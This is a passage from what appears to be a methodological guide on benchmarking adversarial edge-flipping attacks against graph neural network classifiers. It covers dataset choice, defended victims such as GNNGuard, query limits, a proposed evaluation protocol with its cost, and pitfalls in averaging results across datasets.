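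Most of the evidence on query attacks comes from message-passing classifiers, so at least one victim should be a different kind of model, such as a graph transformer. In a graph transformer, every node can take information from every other node, and edges typically enter the calculation through added features or restrictions. GRABNEL's surrogate counts neighbourhood patterns that a GCN or GIN also responds to, so GRABNEL may have an advantage against those models that it would lose against a transformer. *Blackknife* includes a transformer among its five victim architectures, but all five classify nodes, and the attack makes no queries.

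### Size, density and test sets

The three or four datasets in a comparison should differ in ways that could change the ranking of the attacks. The table shows how much the TU datasets used by Wan and colleagues vary. All but the first column are this report's calculations for a graph of average size. The last column shows the number of queries per flip when 1,000 queries are divided equally among the flips that a 5% edge budget allows.

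| Dataset | Graphs | Node pairs | Pairs with an edge | Flips at 5% | Queries per flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-M | 1,500 | 78 | 84% | 4 | 250 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 741 | 10% | 4 | 250 |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 2,738 | 90% | 123 | 8 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 4,999 | 129,000 | 0.5% | 30 | 33 |

A comparison on small graphs alone would miss the cases where a surrogate could help most. With 250 queries per flip, an attacker can try every pair of nodes in an average IMDB-M graph three times, so a surrogate can add little. On REDDIT-MULTI-5K, 33 queries cover only 0.03% of the pairs.

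Small datasets also limit the number of targets. If the test set is a tenth of PROTEINS, it has 111 graphs, and a victim with 71.7% accuracy classifies about 80 of them correctly, which is too few for 100 targets. A fifth of the dataset gives about 160 correctly classified graphs, which is enough. Five splits can then supply 500 different targets if their test sets don't overlap, but random splits would repeat some graphs.

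The victim shouldn't see the test graphs during training. This is a problem in node classification, where the usual set-up trains the victim on the whole graph and hides only the test labels. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that a classifier could then appear perfectly robust by memorising the clean graph. They therefore leave the test nodes out of the training graph, whereas Ngo and colleagues use the usual set-up.

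Whole-graph classifiers avoid the problem if no test graph has a copy in the training set, so the tester should remove duplicates before splitting the data. Small graphs are the most likely to be identical. Wan and colleagues dropped Twitter discussions with fewer than five nodes because so many had similar structures.

### Molecules and programs that still work

On some datasets, most edge flips produce something that can't exist. For example, a carbon atom normally forms four bonds, so adding a fifth gives an invalid molecule. Even if the altered molecule is valid, only a chemist or a laboratory test can tell whether its true class has changed. In a program's call graph, an attacker can often add a call in code that never runs, but deleting a call usually changes what the program does.

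The tester should build these rules into the search. In their component-counting experiment, Wan and colleagues submitted only flips that preserved the true class, so invalid graphs used no queries. *Blackknife* rewires only within an edge type, so it never creates a kind of link that is invalid in the data.

Filtering out broken programs only after the attack gives a misleading result. Suppose an attack fools the victim on 80 of 100 programs, but 50 of those 80 no longer run once altered. The remaining 30 may understate what an attacker could achieve, because a search restricted to working programs might have found alternatives for many of the others.

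Social graphs such as IMDB-M suit a first comparison of attacks because the tester doesn't have to check whether an altered graph is physically possible, though its true class may still have changed. To support a claim about malware detectors, the tester should use real programs, and rebuild and run at least a sample of the altered ones.

### Defended victims

GNNGuard was the strongest defence in the benchmark on the citation graphs. It estimates how similar the two nodes joined by each edge are, and reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes or removes them. The table gives the success rate of the best of the seven attacks with one change, against an undefended GCN and against GNNGuard.

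| Dataset | GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 32.1% | 8.4% |
| Citeseer | 34.5% | 4.7% |
| PubMed | 35.9% | 6.5% |
| Chameleon | 62.4% | 0.0% |

Averaged over all seven attacks and the three citation graphs, the rate against GNNGuard rises from 5.5% with one change to 17.6% with five.

The zero on Chameleon occurred because neighbours there are so dissimilar that GNNGuard removed every edge. The classifier then ignored the graph, which left the attacks nothing to influence, so the result isn't a success for the defence. The same could happen with molecules, whose bonds often join different elements, so a tester should report how many original edges a defence removes and how accurate the victim is afterwards.

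On Squirrel, four of the attacks have the same poisoning success rate against GNNGuard, 35.73%, whether they make one change or five. Since the rate doesn't vary with the attack or the number of changes, it probably has another cause, such as unstable training or an error in the test code. Running the evaluation on unmodified graphs would help to find that cause.

All these attacks chose their changes without knowing about GNNGuard. This can overstate robustness, as the four-node path shows. Suppose each node also has a second feature, with values 0, 1, 2 and 2 for nodes 1 to 4, and the defended classifier deletes any edge whose ends differ by more than 1 before it adds up the squared degrees. It keeps every edge of the original path, so the total is still 10. Against the undefended classifier, adding either 1–3 or 2–4 works equally well. The defence deletes 1–3 but keeps 2–4, and adding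 2–4 raises the total to 18 and changes the class. An attacker who doesn't know about the defence may pick 1–3 and fail, while one who does will pick 2–4 and succeed.

This is why Mujkanovic and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Ngo and colleagues consider fully adaptive attacks outside the scope of their benchmark, but they ran an adaptive version of PR-BCD on two other defences, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN. Adapting the attack made little difference overall and sometimes made it worse. With two changes on Cora, the adaptive version made RobustGCN misclassify 49.3% of the targets, compared with 58.0% for the ordinary version. An attacker who knows more can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so this result suggests that the adaptation was poor. It is only weak evidence that adaptation doesn't matter, and it isn't evidence about GNNGuard.

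Query attacks have an advantage here because they can query the defended victim itself. In the four-node example, an attacker with score access would see that adding edge 1–3 leaves the total at 10 and would try another pair.

A defence can still waste an attacker's queries. If it prunes most added edges, most trial flips return the original score, which gives the search no information about which flips to try next. A search that applies the pruning rule when choosing candidates can skip those flips. The tester should therefore run each query attack twice on a defended victim, once unchanged and once with the rule added. If the defence is randomised, the attack also needs to average several answers for the same graph, and each answer counts as a query.

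### Limits on queries

A defence can also limit what the victim's answers reveal, by adding noise to the scores, rounding them or returning only the top label, or it can look for suspicious patterns in the queries. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GraphIP-Bench*, tested both kinds against a different threat, in which an attacker uses a classifier's answers to train a copy of it. They ran twelve of these attacks and twelve defences with equal query budgets, shared data splits and a single tuning procedure.

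Copying a classifier was easy at medium query budgets, even against most of the defences. This result doesn't carry over directly to edge flipping. Someone copying a classifier typically queries many different inputs, which should be harder to notice than an edge-flipping attack's many versions of one graph. Rounding the scores may also hinder an edge-flipping attack more, because a search that moves one flip at a time relies on small changes in the score. A tester can measure this effect by repeating the attack with scores rounded to two decimal places, then to one.

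An attacker could also get around query limits by training a copy of the classifier with ordinary-looking queries and then attacking the copy with full access to its weights. A query limit wouldn't affect *Blackknife* at all.

Zhao and colleagues organised their benchmark in a useful way. They state whether the victim returns labels or scores and whether it limits the rate of queries, and they run every attack against every defended classifier. Their results also show that three runs are too few to rank an attack whose results vary widely. On one dataset, with a tenth of the full query budget, one attack's copy agreed with the victim on 67.9% of the test nodes, with a standard deviation of 45.4 points over three seeds.

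### A protocol and its cost

The following protocol suits a comparison of score-based attacks on whole-graph classifiers. It uses the access and edge rules given earlier, with a 5% edge budget.

- **Datasets:** IMDB-M, PROTEINS and REDDIT-MULTI-5K, each with five non-overlapping test sets of 20%, and with 10% of the graphs for validation.
- **Victims:** a GCN, a GIN, a graph transformer and a defended GCN. The tester tunes each on validation accuracy with 20 combinations of settings per split, then retrains it with three seeds.
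- **Targets:** 100 test graphs per split, 25 from each quarter by number of edges. All victims get the same targets if they all classify enough graphs correctly. If they don't, each gets its own list, and comparisons between victims use only the shared graphs.
- **Attacks:** random search, SequentialRandom, a genetic algorithm, GRABNEL and the new attack, with equal tuning on validation graphs.
- **Queries:** at most 1,000 per target, stopping at the first success.

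This makes 100 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 90,000 attacks and at most 90 million queries. The actual number of queries will be lower because successful attacks stop early. Tuning the attacks as described above adds at most 12 million queries if the tester tunes them once for each victim and dataset. An attack that makes no queries needs one submission per target for scoring, so including one as a sixth attack adds only 18,000 submissions.

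If the victim classifiers run locally at 1,000 graphs per second, the 90 million queries take 25 hours. GRABNEL's own calculations take far longer. It would make 18,000 of the attacks, each with up to 200 rounds of five queries, and each round takes 0.5 to 0.7 seconds on small graphs. That comes to three to four weeks on one desktop computer, and the larger Reddit graphs would take longer. If a classifier charges for each query, the 90 million queries are the main cost.

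The next table shows what each cut saves on its own. The intervals are this reference's calculations for one attack on one victim and dataset. They assume that the ASR is 60% and that a quarter of the variance comes from differences between runs on the same target.

| Cut | Queries left | 95% interval | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 million | ±3.9 points | – |
| 3 seeds to 1 | 30 million | ±4.3 points | How much repeated runs differ |
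| 100 targets to 50 | 45 million | ±5.5 points | Small differences and detail by graph size |
| 5 splits to 3 | 54 million | ±5.1 points | Two fifths of the targets and trained victims |
| 1,000 queries to 500 | 45 million | ±3.9 points | Successes after query 500 |
| 4 victims to 2 | 45 million | ±3.9 points | Evidence about other kinds of classifier |
| 3 datasets to 2 | 60 million | ±3.9 points | A third case when two datasets disagree |

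For deciding which attack is better, the extra seeds are the first thing to cut, because they account for two thirds of the queries and add little precision. The five splits still provide five separately trained copies of each victim. Halving the number of targets as well leaves 15 million queries and an interval of about ±6 points.

The seeds matter more when comparing the robustness of victim classifiers than when comparing attacks. The intervals in the table leave out differences between trained copies of the same classifier, which can be as large as the 14-point standard deviation given earlier for Wan and colleagues' GIN. If the copies varied independently by that much, the standard error would be 3.6 points with 15 copies and 6.3 with five. Much of this variation cancels out when two attacks are compared, because both face the same copies, but it doesn't cancel when a GIN is compared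 with a GCN.

If the tester lowered the query limit to 500, they would have to rerun GRABNEL and SequentialRandom, which divide the limit among their stages and would change stages sooner. Random search behaves the same up to query 500 whatever the limit, so the tester could cut its curve off there. Dropping SequentialRandom would save a fifth of the queries, but it would be the worst cut, because nothing else in the list shows whether the new attack gains anything from its model.

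### Combining results across datasets

An average over datasets can hide the most important result. In the benchmark, Nettack and PR-BCD look almost equal on average against GraphSAGE with four changes per target. The averages in the last row were calculated for this reference, not taken from the benchmark.

| Dataset | Nettack | PR-BCD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 60.9% | 45.7% | +15.2 |
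| Citeseer | 62.3% | 49.7% | +12.5 |
| PubMed | 42.9% | 28.1% | +14.8 |
| Squirrel | 24.8% | 42.9% | −18.1 |
| Chameleon | 11.5% | 30.1% | −18.7 |
| Average | 40.5% | 39.3% | +1.2 |

Nettack is clearly better on the three citation graphs and PR-BCD on the two Wikipedia graphs, so the near tie overall depends on the mix of graphs. A third Wikipedia graph with the same results as Chameleon would put PR-BCD ahead.

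Average ranks have problems too. A lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 50, and adding or removing a third attack can change the gap in average rank between two others. Tied attacks should share the average of the places they occupy, but published ranks don't always follow this rule. In the poisoning results for GNNGuard on the Wikipedia graphs, L1D-RND, PGD, PR-BCD and SGA have identical success rates in all ten columns, yet their average ranks are 1.0, 3.3, 4.3 and 5.3. Giving each tie to the attack listed higher in the table produces exactly these ranks.

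Missing results can also distort an average. Ngo and colleagues stopped any job that took more than 120 hours, so their Squirrel results omit GIN and PNA, and their OGB-Arxiv results cover only three attacks and two victims. Averaging over whatever finished would compare attacks on different sets of victims. When comparing two attacks, the tester should average only over the combinations that both completed and list the rest as failures to finish.

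Comparing two attacks on three datasets and four victim classifiers gives only twelve differences, so a paper can report each one with its paired interval. If one attack is better on some datasets and worse on others, with intervals that exclude zero in both cases, that reversal is the main finding and should be reported before any average. The next step is to look for a cause, such as density or graph size, and test it on another dataset chosen for that property.

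If the same attack does better on all three datasets, an average that weights them equally is a reasonable summary, but it describes only those datasets. If two attacks were equally good, one of them would still win on all three a quarter of the time by chance. Testing four victims on each dataset doesn't give twelve independent tests.
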